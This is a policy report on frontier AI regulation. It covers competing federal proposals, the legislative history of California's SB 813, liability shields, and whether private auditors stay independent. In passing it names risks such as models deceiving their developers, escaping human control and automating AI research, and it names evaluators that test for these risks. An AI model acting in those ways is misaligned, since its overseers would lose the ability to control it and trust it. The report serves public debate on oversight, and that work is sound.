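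Thresholds are supposed to spare smaller companies, but legislators can set them too low. In October 2026 Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, which would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53, as frontier AI. Sacks wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right that more companies cross a fixed computing threshold as computing gets cheaper. Although he says existing law is enough, he conceded in the same post that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies."

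Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, puts more emphasis on China. He told a hearing in May 2025 that the United States would win the AI race by innovating faster, and that European-style regulation would hold it back. His SANDBOX Act, introduced that September, would let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules that obstruct their AI products. Cruz therefore thinks some areas already have too much law. The argument about China is weak against disclosure rules, because they add little work, but much stronger against rules that make a company wait.

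### Why government might have to set the standards

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had called SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard, argues for binding government standards in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. It first objects that companies define safety for themselves, as they still can under SB 53. ARI says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its safety commitments or worked around them over the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this.

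ARI also finds that no market of independent private checkers exists yet, so a law that relied on one would have nobody competent to enforce it. Even a good private checker could not order a company to withdraw a dangerous model. ARI concludes that private bodies can help the government but not replace it.

Officials have already begun to control releases without a statute that sets out how. ARI says that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme and says officials have never specified their criteria. If that is right, developers may not be free to release what they like even without new rules. Someone who distrusts government might reasonably prefer written standards and a right to go to court to informal White House instructions.

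### ARI's framework

In August 2026 the group set out a full plan in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The plan would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The regulator would review the computing threshold regularly and try to replace it with one based on what models can do. The rules would apply to models a company uses only internally as well as those it releases.

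Each developer would publish a safety framework covering five kinds of risk:

- Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- Offensive hacking
- The automation of AI research
- Harmful manipulation, such as large influence operations by foreign states
- Models that act against their developers' intentions or escape human control

For each risk, the developer would have to explain its tests and why they are sufficient, state which results would make it act, and say when it would alert federal authorities. It would also name an officer responsible for the framework. These requirements resemble SB 53's, but under ARI's plan the regulator would also set minimum standards for what the frameworks contain and update those standards regularly, drawing on companies' practices, government analysis and independent research.

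The standards could become stricter but never less protective. If a developer proved that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of everyone in the next cycle. ARI wants to stop companies from backsliding, and this rule probably would. It would also let a rich developer raise its rivals' costs by demonstrating an expensive safeguard and waiting for the regulator to adopt it. And if researchers found that a required test measured the wrong thing, the regulator might struggle to prove that a cheaper replacement was equally protective.

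Government examiners would then check whether each developer follows its framework and whether that framework meets the federal standards. One group of officials would test the models, while another would inspect the company's practices, much as the Federal Reserve keeps standing teams on the largest banks. The examiners might find that a model had crossed a danger threshold without any response from the company, or that the company had never run the tests it promised. Incident reports and protected whistleblowers could also trigger an examination.

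Private verifiers might eventually take over part of this work. First, an official such as the Secretary of Commerce would have to certify that enough capable verifiers existed for a particular risk. Each developer would then be examined by both the government and a private verifier that the developer chose. In a final phase, two private verifiers would examine each developer, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. Only the government could ever judge whether a framework was adequate, and it would always conduct some examinations itself so that its staff kept their skills. The plan works even if a private market never develops, but it needs money and experts from the start, and Ball expects Congress to be stingy with both.

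ARI proposes a separate reporting system for the automation of AI research because it could speed up every other danger and outpace the regulator's standards. Developers would confidentially report figures every quarter, such as the share of computing power used by AI systems doing research on their own and how much of that work a person reviews. They would have to report major changes within four business days. ARI borrowed this schedule from the reports that public companies file for investors. No developer would face a penalty merely for truthfully reporting something alarming.

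Finally, designated senior officials could order a company to stop developing or using a model, or to recall it. An emergency order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was happening or imminent. These limits are sensible, but ARI would also write conditions for stopping into each developer's framework, and it suggests that work should halt whenever there is a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. A regulator could then apparently avoid the limits by disputing a safeguard, which could hold up a model for months without the regulator having to show a judge that harm was imminent.

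Compliance would give a developer no protection from lawsuits. States could pass stricter laws, and the system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Conservatives may like the expiry date but are likely to object to the category of harmful manipulation, because officials who decide whether an AI system manipulates the public may come close to judging political speech.

### Amodei's plan

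In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the danger depends on how people build and govern AI. He considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but wants to "slow down enough to navigate it safely." He proposes a five-part law, which Stanton (2026) describes in some detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

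Companies would first have to assess the risks of every new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or private organizations they license, would then test the models for loss of control and for biological, cyber and other national security risks. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block a release, internal use or even training. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials cannot make them secretly or arbitrarily.

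The third part would place outside evaluators in each company, with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei had first suggested this in September and compared it to bank supervision. Hill objected that bank examiners can order a bank to drop a line of business or replace its managers, whereas these evaluators could only investigate and report. The November plan partly addresses Hill's objection, because the government could act on the evaluators' findings.

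Amodei's fourth proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

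The last part would block the training or use of models whose capabilities had passed set levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh (2026), an investor and commentator, calls the combination of testing and thresholds "close to a license to train" in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. That seems fair. ARI would let officials stop a company in an emergency or when it failed to meet a standard, but Amodei's thresholds could stop one even without an emergency.

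This goes well beyond Anthropic's June 2026 framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which asked for published risk reports and at least one independent evaluator for each developer. In answer to Sacks's suggestion that the companies simply slow down, Amodei now says voluntary measures cannot be a complete solution, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. The same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay that also called for limits on how capable AI becomes, but Parekh points out that it named no role for government.

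Amodei also rejects relying on lawsuits alone. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that regulation should add to existing liability without weakening it, and that compliance should not protect a company in court. His plan therefore conflicts with both Ball's safe harbor and Sacks's reliance on liability.

The hardest objection to the plan is that it could shrink the American lead over China. Parekh notes that Amodei himself puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. If a 90-day wait delayed the next model by the full 90 days, it would use up half of a six-month lead, and the wait could apply again to the model after that. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Amodei would make up the lost time by blocking China's access to advanced chips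 and American data centers, protecting model weights and cracking down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. The plan therefore depends on export controls and security measures that might fail.

### Is this regulatory capture?

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because it would create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but startups cannot afford. He also wrote that it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. Other conservatives were also skeptical. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asked who would benefit most from the rules, and Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), in National Review, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

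The suspicion is natural, since Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier and can pay for more evaluators and lawyers than almost any new competitor. But a law's effects depend mostly on which companies it covers, and we can infer little about them from Amodei's motives. Parekh describes the plan as applying only to companies at or near the frontier, so a business that adapts a small model for its own use would be exempt. The plan would also slow Anthropic down and leave it exposed to the lawsuits that Sacks wants to preserve.

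Sacks's objection is stronger against actual bills, such as the October draft, which has a low threshold. It would also apply to a startup about to reach the frontier, which would take on all five sets of duties at once. Congress could raise the threshold to protect such companies, but the law would then miss some dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Any law narrow enough to satisfy Sacks would not cover those models.

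### Hawley against Sacks

Some Republicans want the government to do far more than Sacks would accept. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing program at the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and has long experience with nuclear weapons. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join the program before releasing them and hand over material such as code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

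As introduced, the bill requires developers to take part but doesn't seem to require their models to pass, so a company could apparently release a model even after an alarming result. The department would, however, use what it learned to write a plan for permanent federal oversight. It would also have to give Congress options, including nationalization, for dealing with superintelligence if that seemed likely to arrive. The bill is very far from Sacks's view that safety is up to the developers.

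Hawley and Sacks both present themselves as opponents of powerful technology companies. Hawley doubts that the companies will examine themselves honestly, so he wants federal scientists to do it. Sacks wants fewer rules because he expects the companies to end up writing whatever rules the government enforces. They are closer on lawsuits, since Hawley has sponsored a bill with the Democrat Dick Durbin to let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law, which would provide some of the legal pressure that Sacks assumes already exists.

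This division will matter more after January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. A political scientist whom Stanton interviewed expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation Democrats pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republicans to side with Hawley.

### Four points of disagreement

Supporters of these proposals, including private governance and disclosure, disagree on four points. One is the role of lawsuits. Sacks would rely on them, ARI and Amodei would keep them alongside regulation, and Ball's 2025 framework would block many lawsuits against companies that get certified. Another is whether private verifiers can stay independent of the companies they check. Ball trusts competition and the threat of losing a license to keep verifiers honest, while ARI wants government examiners to back them up permanently.

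They also disagree about whether disclosure is enough. Ball's draft statute requires little beyond it, Sacks fears what it will lead to, and Amodei now thinks it is insufficient. Finally, they disagree about whether the states or the federal government should decide. Cruz backed a ten-year halt to state AI laws in 2025, whereas Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling."

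## Should certification protect developers from lawsuits?

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given the makers and users of certified AI systems almost complete protection from injury suits. The version Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 included neither that protection nor the certificate.

### The bill of March 2025

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text on March 26, 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

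Under the new text, the state's Attorney General would designate one or more private regulators, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs), for three years at a time. An applicant would have to submit a plan for checking that developers took "heightened care" to prevent injury and property damage. The plan would have to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion, and models that act on their own or escape their developer's control. The Attorney General could reject an applicant but not change its plan.

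Certification was voluntary. A developer that obtained a certificate gained the affirmative defense against claims over injury or property damage. Any other defendant could use the defense too, but it didn't cover intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury suggested that a certificate could become "a strategic asset that delivers legal protection and reputational advantage."

Ball's April 2025 framework offers a much narrower shield. It protects only the certified developer, and only when someone else misuses the model. Unlike the March text, it makes exceptions for recklessness and gross negligence and excludes physical products such as self-driving cars.

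These differences affect the outcome of an example that the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysts used against the bill. In the example, a developer gets a certificate for self-driving software and sells the software to a company that runs a fleet of cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on public roads anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the March text, the pedestrian's family could not recover damages from either company. The bill's only penalty would have been that the MRO could lose its designation.

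Under Ball's framework, the family could sue both companies, because nobody misused the software and the safe harbor covers neither cars nor the companies that deploy AI. The example is a good argument against the March text, but not against every safe harbor. Ball's version has a smaller problem of the same kind, since in the worm case it would still protect a certified developer whose safeguards were careless but not grossly so.

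### Would protection make companies careless?

Liability compensates victims and gives companies a reason to avoid harming people. The committee's analysts argued that the March text removed that reason. A certified developer would gain little by looking for dangers that its MRO had not asked about. Companies that deployed a certified model would have a reason not to look at all, because they would lose their defense only for intentional misconduct, which is much harder to prove against a company that never examined the risks.

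In a letter that the analysis quotes, three advocacy groups for consumers and children gave a more extreme example, in which an armed drone running on certified AI accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The developer would escape liability even if the MRO had already begun to withdraw the certificate, because the defense depended only on whether it was in force when the injury happened.

The analysts also thought SB 1047 would have set a minimum standard for AI safety, although many people considered it too high. They thought SB 813 would in effect have set a maximum, because developers would have needed to do only enough to keep their certificates.

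Supporters could reply that the certificate required more than negligence law does. According to the bill's findings, reducing litigation risk "promotes heightened care and adherence to best practices." That care is presumably stricter than the ordinary care a court would require, and experts would have checked it before an accident instead of years afterward. The certificate also came with continuing duties. An MRO's plan had to explain how developers would report newly discovered risks, which updates would need a new certificate, and how a developer that fell short would correct the problem. The MRO had to decertify models that no longer met its requirements, so a developer that stopped looking for dangers could have lost its protection.

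This reply would be convincing if the bill had defined "heightened care," but the bill left the definition to each MRO. The Consumer Attorneys of California objected that injured people would still lose their rights if an MRO set inadequate standards, and that good standards would help a company in court even without a liability shield.

The second half of the objection is overstated. A company that has taken every reasonable precaution may still spend years in court, or lose because a jury makes a mistake, so even careful companies benefit from protection. Whether that protection makes companies less careful depends on what the private regulator's standard requires.

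### One precaution under three rules

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $0.5 million and cuts the chance of a $200 million harm from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. The precaution lowers the expected loss from $2 million to $0.8 million. Because this $1.2 million reduction exceeds its cost, a developer that omits the precaution is negligent under Learned Hand's formula.

If a developer skips the precaution and the harm occurs, the victims must also show that the precaution would probably have prevented it. They can, because the precaution would have prevented 60 percent of such harms, and a civil plaintiff only has to show that something is more likely than not. A developer that skips the precaution therefore faces a 1 percent chance of owing $200 million, or $2 million on average, while one that takes it owes nothing if the courts make no mistakes.

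The table compares ordinary negligence law with two versions of a full shield. It leaves out certification fees and legal costs.

| Rule | Developer's cheapest choice | Developer's expected cost | Victims' expected uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Take the precaution | $0.5 million | $0.8 million |
| Full shield, and the standard requires the precaution | Take the precaution | $0.5 million | $0.8 million |
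| Full shield, and the standard omits the precaution | Skip the precaution | $0 | $2 million |

Under ordinary negligence law, the developer spends $0.5 million on the precaution to avoid $2 million in expected damages. If the shield's standard requires the precaution, the developer still takes it, and the victims are no worse off because they could not have recovered from a careful developer. If the standard omits the precaution, the developer is not liable for skipping it. It saves $0.5 million, and the victims' expected loss rises by $1.2 million.

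If courts never made mistakes, a shield from lawsuits could match negligence law but could not improve on it, except by saving legal costs. The case for a shield therefore depends on what kinds of mistakes courts make.

Juries may blame careful developers. Suppose a developer takes the precaution but would still lose one case in four if the harm happened. Its expected liability is then $0.2 million, plus the cost of defending itself. Fear of such verdicts might lead it to withhold a useful model or to buy expensive safeguards that would impress a jury but do little to prevent harm. A shield with a good standard would prevent this waste, but victims would lose the compensation that juries sometimes wrongly awarded them.

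Courts may also let careless developers off. A victim may never trace a worm to the model that wrote it, or a judge may hold that only the criminal is responsible. Suppose that for these reasons only one claim in five succeeds against a developer that skipped the precaution. The developer's expected liability is then $0.4 million, less than the precaution costs, so it skips it. A private regulator that required the precaution would cut the victims' expected uncompensated loss from $1.6 million to $0.8 million.

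But certification is voluntary, and this developer would have to spend $0.5 million to remove an expected liability of $0.4 million. It would not seek certification unless the certificate also saved it more than $0.1 million in legal costs. Avoiding liability would justify the expense by itself only if claims succeeded at least a quarter of the time. The incentive is also weak when a developer has too little money to pay claims in full. If this one had only $40 million, a 1 percent chance of losing all of it would again be an expected loss of $0.4 million.

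Offering developers protection from lawsuits in return for accepting private governance works only if lawsuits remain a serious threat, as Leicht pointed out. This objection is hard to answer, because developers will value the protection least where courts do least to enforce care, which is where private standards could help most. The threat currently seems serious for harm to a developer's own customers, since OpenAI faces dozens of such suits. It is less certain for crimes that customers commit against strangers, because courts have yet to settle what developers owe in those cases.

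A legislature could avoid the problem by making certification compulsory, as Hadfield and Clark propose, or by relying on other rewards. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysts suggested that a certificate might be worth having simply because customers and government purchasers would trust it. That could attract companies that sell to hospitals or banks, but it would do much less to attract a developer that keeps its best models for internal use.

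The example is also simpler than frontier AI because it involves a single precaution that everyone knows about. A developer may discover a new danger, and a cheap way to reduce it, months after its annual audit. Negligence law requires the developer to act on what it knows, but with a shield it might not have to until the private regulator updated its standard. The analysts similarly wrote that no certification process could anticipate every risk of a complex AI system. Legislators could withdraw the shield from a developer that ignores a danger it has discovered. Ball's exceptions for recklessness and gross negligence would cover the worst such cases.

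### How the protection disappeared

The Judiciary Committee approved SB 813 by 10 votes to 0 on April 29, 2025, after McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption. The amended text, published on May 1, applied the presumption only to lawsuits against developers, so the fleet company in the pedestrian example would have faced an ordinary negligence suit.

The presumption was so easy to rebut that it would not have changed the developer's decision in the worked example. So the amendment addressed most of the concern about carelessness, but it also removed most of the incentive to seek a certificate.

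The bill then stalled over its cost to the state. Analysts for the Senate Appropriations Committee expected significant costs for the state's Department of Justice and possibly for the courts, where staff time for an eight-hour day comes to about $10,500. They thought the presumption might encourage people to bring claims they otherwise would not have. That seems unlikely, since the presumption favored the defendant. The committee held the bill on May 23, which stopped it for the year.

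McNerney brought SB 813 back on January 5, 2026 with a new structure and no presumption. Official analyses from as late as August 2026 include an old cost estimate that describes the presumption, which can make the change look more recent than it was. The table shows how the bill's main terms changed.

| Version | State body in charge | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | Attorney General | Certification is an affirmative defense, except for intentional misconduct |
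| May 1, 2025 | Attorney General | Certification creates a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 5, 2026 | A new AI standards commission | None stated |
| July 2, 2026 | A new AI standards commission | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |
| September 9, 2026 (enacted) | Government Operations Agency | Same as in July |

The January version renamed the private regulators independent verification organizations (IVOs) and required more of them than any other version did. It required each applicant to define an acceptable level of risk, choose measurements that would show whether a model had reached it, and set targets for those measurements. IVOs would still have certified models, but the certificate no longer had any stated effect in court. The Senate passed this version 31 to 7 on January 27.

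In June McNerney replaced certification with audits under two sets of standards. Auditors would use minimum compliance standards to check whether an AI system met California law, and advanced safety standards to check whether it went well beyond the law. Only IVOs would be qualified to apply the advanced standards. Analysts for the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the IVOs "super-auditors." That committee's amendments, included in the July 2 text, added the sentence about audits as evidence.

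The Assembly's fiscal analysts estimated in August that the commission would cost the state tens of millions of dollars on an ongoing basis. Later that month legislators removed the commission and both sets of standards, probably at least partly to save money.

The Assembly passed what remained of the bill by 67 votes to 6 on August 30, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the same day. The official bill history records the Senate vote as 37 to 0, while LegiScan's *CA SB813* lists it as 39 to 0. Newsom signed the bill on September 9 as Chapter 179 of the year's statutes.

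### What the enacted law does

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide what an AI auditor must show before the state will designate it as an IVO. At a minimum, the agency must consider whether the auditor can assess an AI system's risks, employs people with enough technical expertise, and is independent of the companies it examines. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance after misstatements in an audit report or lapses in cybersecurity. It must follow existing auditing standards where practical.

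The agency must convene working groups to help identify standards and develop the criteria, and report their findings to the legislature. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report summarizing its standards and methods and describing relevant changes in its governance or funding. The first report is due no sooner than twelve months after designation, so if the agency takes all the time it is allowed, no reports will arrive before 2029.

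The law does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. It creates no liability merely for failing to meet a standard, and the agency must state on its website that it does not endorse any AI system. The law also does not provide for certifying models, even those that pass every test.

An audit can still serve as evidence in a lawsuit. If the developer in the worm case had passed an audit before releasing its model, it could show the audit to the jury, and the hospital could answer that the auditor never tested how well the safeguards stopped criminals. The jury would decide how much weight to give the audit. Courts already treat compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable care, so the law changes little here beyond making it harder for a judge to exclude the audit as irrelevant.

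The relevant sentence does not mention IVOs, so an audit by anyone would count if it followed a standard "identified under this chapter." State designation as an IVO might impress a jury, but the law gives it no legal weight. It is also unclear which standards the state has identified. The July version referred to standards that a commission would publish. The final law instead has the agency look at existing standards while it writes criteria for auditors, and does not expressly require an official list of those that count in court.

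The law makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" relevant, whether or not the company did well. A hospital could therefore use a critical audit against the developer. This is sensible, because a company that ignored its auditor's warning has probably been careless. But it gives a company that expects criticism a reason not to order a voluntary audit, and SB 813 offers little to offset that risk.

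### The auditor registry

AB 1405, a companion bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, addresses a more basic problem, which is that anyone can claim to be an AI auditor. The 2025 version would have required auditors to enroll with the Government Operations Agency before conducting audits mandated by state law. Companies could have looked up auditors in a central list, and people could have reported auditors' misconduct. In 2026 McNerney and Bauer-Kahan announced that the two bills would work together, with AB 1405 creating the general registry and SB 813 identifying the auditors with special expertise.

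In July 2026, AB 1405 was still in the Senate Appropriations Committee, and SB 813 could take effect only if AB 1405 also became law. Legislators dropped that condition in August, so SB 813's IVO system does not depend on AB 1405's registry.

The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups opposed AB 1405. They called the existing AI auditing business "virtually non-existent" and wanted auditors to have professional credentials, a duty of confidentiality and legal responsibility for misconduct. The Assembly committee's analysts thought this helped explain why California had never enacted a mandatory AI audit. Legislators had removed the requirement from several bills, including SB 53. Three other bills that still contained an audit requirement were pending in July 2026.

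The best argument for SB 813 as enacted may be that it could produce the qualified auditors a mandatory law would need, even though it gives developers little reason to seek an audit. Illinois will soon require large frontier developers to hire outside auditors, and a developer could choose one that California had already designated.

### Who supported each version

In April 2025 the bill's supporters were its sponsor, Fathom, and 21 individuals. Academics and other AI experts argued in a letter that the technology changes too quickly for traditional agencies, and that independent experts could write strong standards while remaining accountable to government. Consumer groups and plaintiffs' lawyers opposed the bill because of its liability shield.

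Business groups also opposed the bill, even though it would have protected many of their members from lawsuits. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to choose MROs. It also objected to vague terms such as "significant harm" and "heightened care," and to leaving industry out of the MROs. TechNet, which represents technology companies, wanted California to use established standards organizations. It worried that an academic approach would emphasize public disclosures and neglect companies' internal testing.

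These groups seem to have cared less about the shield than about who would write the standards. That would make sense if their members thought courts were unlikely to hold them liable, as in the version of the worked example where most claims fail. They may also have expected a voluntary system to become compulsory later.

The January 2026 version, which no longer reduced anyone's legal risk, satisfied neither side. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) still quotes Fathom's claim that the bill combined "legal risk mitigation, regulatory innovation, and business incentive alignment." Fathom compared IVOs to the private board that writes American accounting standards and to the LEED rating system for green buildings. TechNet complained, fairly, that the new system "lacks clear incentives," though it had also opposed the version with the strongest incentive. By then, the opponents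 also included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, and the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology.

Support broadened once the bill focused on standards for auditors. By July 2026 the supporters included the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, as well as Oakland Privacy and Mothers Against Media Addiction. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, liked the idea of the state setting outcomes and independent experts verifying them, which is closer to Hadfield and Clark's original proposal than to Ball's. Encode asked that the legislature appoint some of the commission's members, and McNerney agreed. The Consumer Attorneys and the three advocacy groups that had attacked the shield were no longer registered as opponents.

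The Chamber of Commerce remained opposed unless McNerney amended the bill further. It argued that seven commissioners could not know enough about medicine, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. TechNet warned that similar proposals in Ohio and Connecticut might leave companies facing conflicting definitions of best practice. California's Department of Technology worried that the commission's work would conflict with its duties under SB 53. The final law makes such a conflict less likely by giving that work to the department's parent agency.

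Neither OpenAI nor the Reason Foundation appears on CalMatters' list of organizations that took a position. But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law that requires outside audits. Ball himself had moved away from a safe harbor by late 2025, shortly before California removed the presumption.

Anthropic joined Fathom and Encode in supporting the final version of the bill. It wrote that ordinary audits examine a company's internal controls, while IVOs would have the skill to test the models themselves and "check the homework" of a developer. It called the bill a "simple but important step" and said California still had to require developers to adopt safeguards that outside experts evaluate.

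The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the final version because it thought a state system was premature and the bill did too little to guarantee that IVOs would be competent. It preferred impact assessments and risk management programs, which companies can carry out themselves. It also feared that giving "identified standards" a role in lawsuits would mean companies were effectively expected to get the voluntary audits.

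That fear is reasonable. The law prevents a court from holding a company liable "solely" for failing to meet a standard, but a plaintiff could still ask the jury why a company had refused an audit that its competitors accepted. If that persuaded juries, ordinary negligence suits would give developers a reason to seek audits, which SB 813 no longer does.

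## Can private verifiers stay independent of the companies they check?

Under SB 813 and most similar plans, a developer picks and pays its own verifier. The verifier's report can help or hurt the developer in court, so the developer has good reason to care who writes it.

Supporters of private governance think competition among verifiers will make them better. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* predicts "a race to the top on evaluations." The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysts warned that the 2025 text of SB 813 could instead create "a race to the bottom."

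Whether private verifiers stay independent depends on what developers want from an audit. A developer that sells to banks may want a demanding verifier whose approval impresses customers, provided they can tell it from a lenient one. A developer that only needs an audit to satisfy the law will want a quick, cheap and favorable one. This can affect the results even without bribery, because a verifier that criticizes a client may lose the next contract, and other developers may hear about the criticism.

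The market for AI verification barely exists, so the best evidence comes from industries that have relied on private auditors for longer.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's air and water, and reports to the state's pollution board. On paper the rules were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. If a firm filed inaccurate reports, the board could decertify it and void its reports for other factories.

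Everyone involved thought the audits were unreliable. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost around $800. Competition had lowered prices, apparently because auditors skipped measurements and made up the numbers.

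The researchers worked with the pollution board to test a different system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half of the factories and made four changes for them:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
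- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also rechecked a sample of those factories without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of the factories met the legal limit for particles in smoke, but 59 percent of the engineers' readings were above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not low enough to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

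The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly on the factories in the new one, so the improvement came from better incentives rather than better auditors.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution at the worst factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

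The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70 percent of the time. It did so less than 10 percent of the time when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits changed behavior mainly where the government was likely to act on them.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much of the effect came from ending the factories' power to choose their auditors. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomize it separately. The trial also lasted only two years, and in a longer one the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors.

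This uncertainty matters for the current dispute over carbon offsets. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) recommends that offset project developers stop choosing and paying their own auditors. Verra, a large carbon-credit registry, replies in *Beyond the Headlines* that companies seeking certification pay their auditors in virtually every regulated industry, and that oversight of the auditors matters more. The evidence from Gujarat partly supports both positions. Written safeguards failed there while factories chose and paid their auditors, but the system that succeeded also had much better oversight.

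Duflo and colleagues think the changes reinforced one another. With rechecks alone, auditors that wanted to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment alone would do little if the fee didn't cover a proper audit.

### Credit ratings and electrical products

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the securities the banks were selling. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on one agency, where an internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team responsible for the ratings business. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency already had staff who could judge the securities more accurately, so hiring more experts would not have fixed its ratings.

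Strobl and Xia, whom Duflo and colleagues also cite, compared a rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. A few large agencies dominated this market, and in theory each should have been careful because it had a valuable reputation to lose. But Duflo and colleagues conclude that even a very concentrated market can't ensure honest reporting without regulatory oversight.

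Private testing has a much better record with electrical products. William Merrill founded Underwriters Laboratories in Chicago in 1894 with support from fire insurers. Manufacturers pay for its tests, much as developers would pay verifiers, yet American retailers and building inspectors still rely on its mark. The insurers lost money when a product started a fire, so they wanted the tests to be strict. Fires were also common enough to expose a weak standard, and the laboratory had so many manufacturers as clients that it could risk offending one.

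A frontier AI verifier would have only a few possible clients, and the disasters it is supposed to prevent may never have happened. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* that insurers might pay for AI audits because they profit from measuring risk accurately. The idea is more promising for common harms such as fraud than for catastrophes, which insurers can't price.

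### How AI evaluators get money and access

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the nonprofits and government institutes that test frontier AI for safety employ only a few hundred specialists full time. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, has between 21 and 50 staff. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff.

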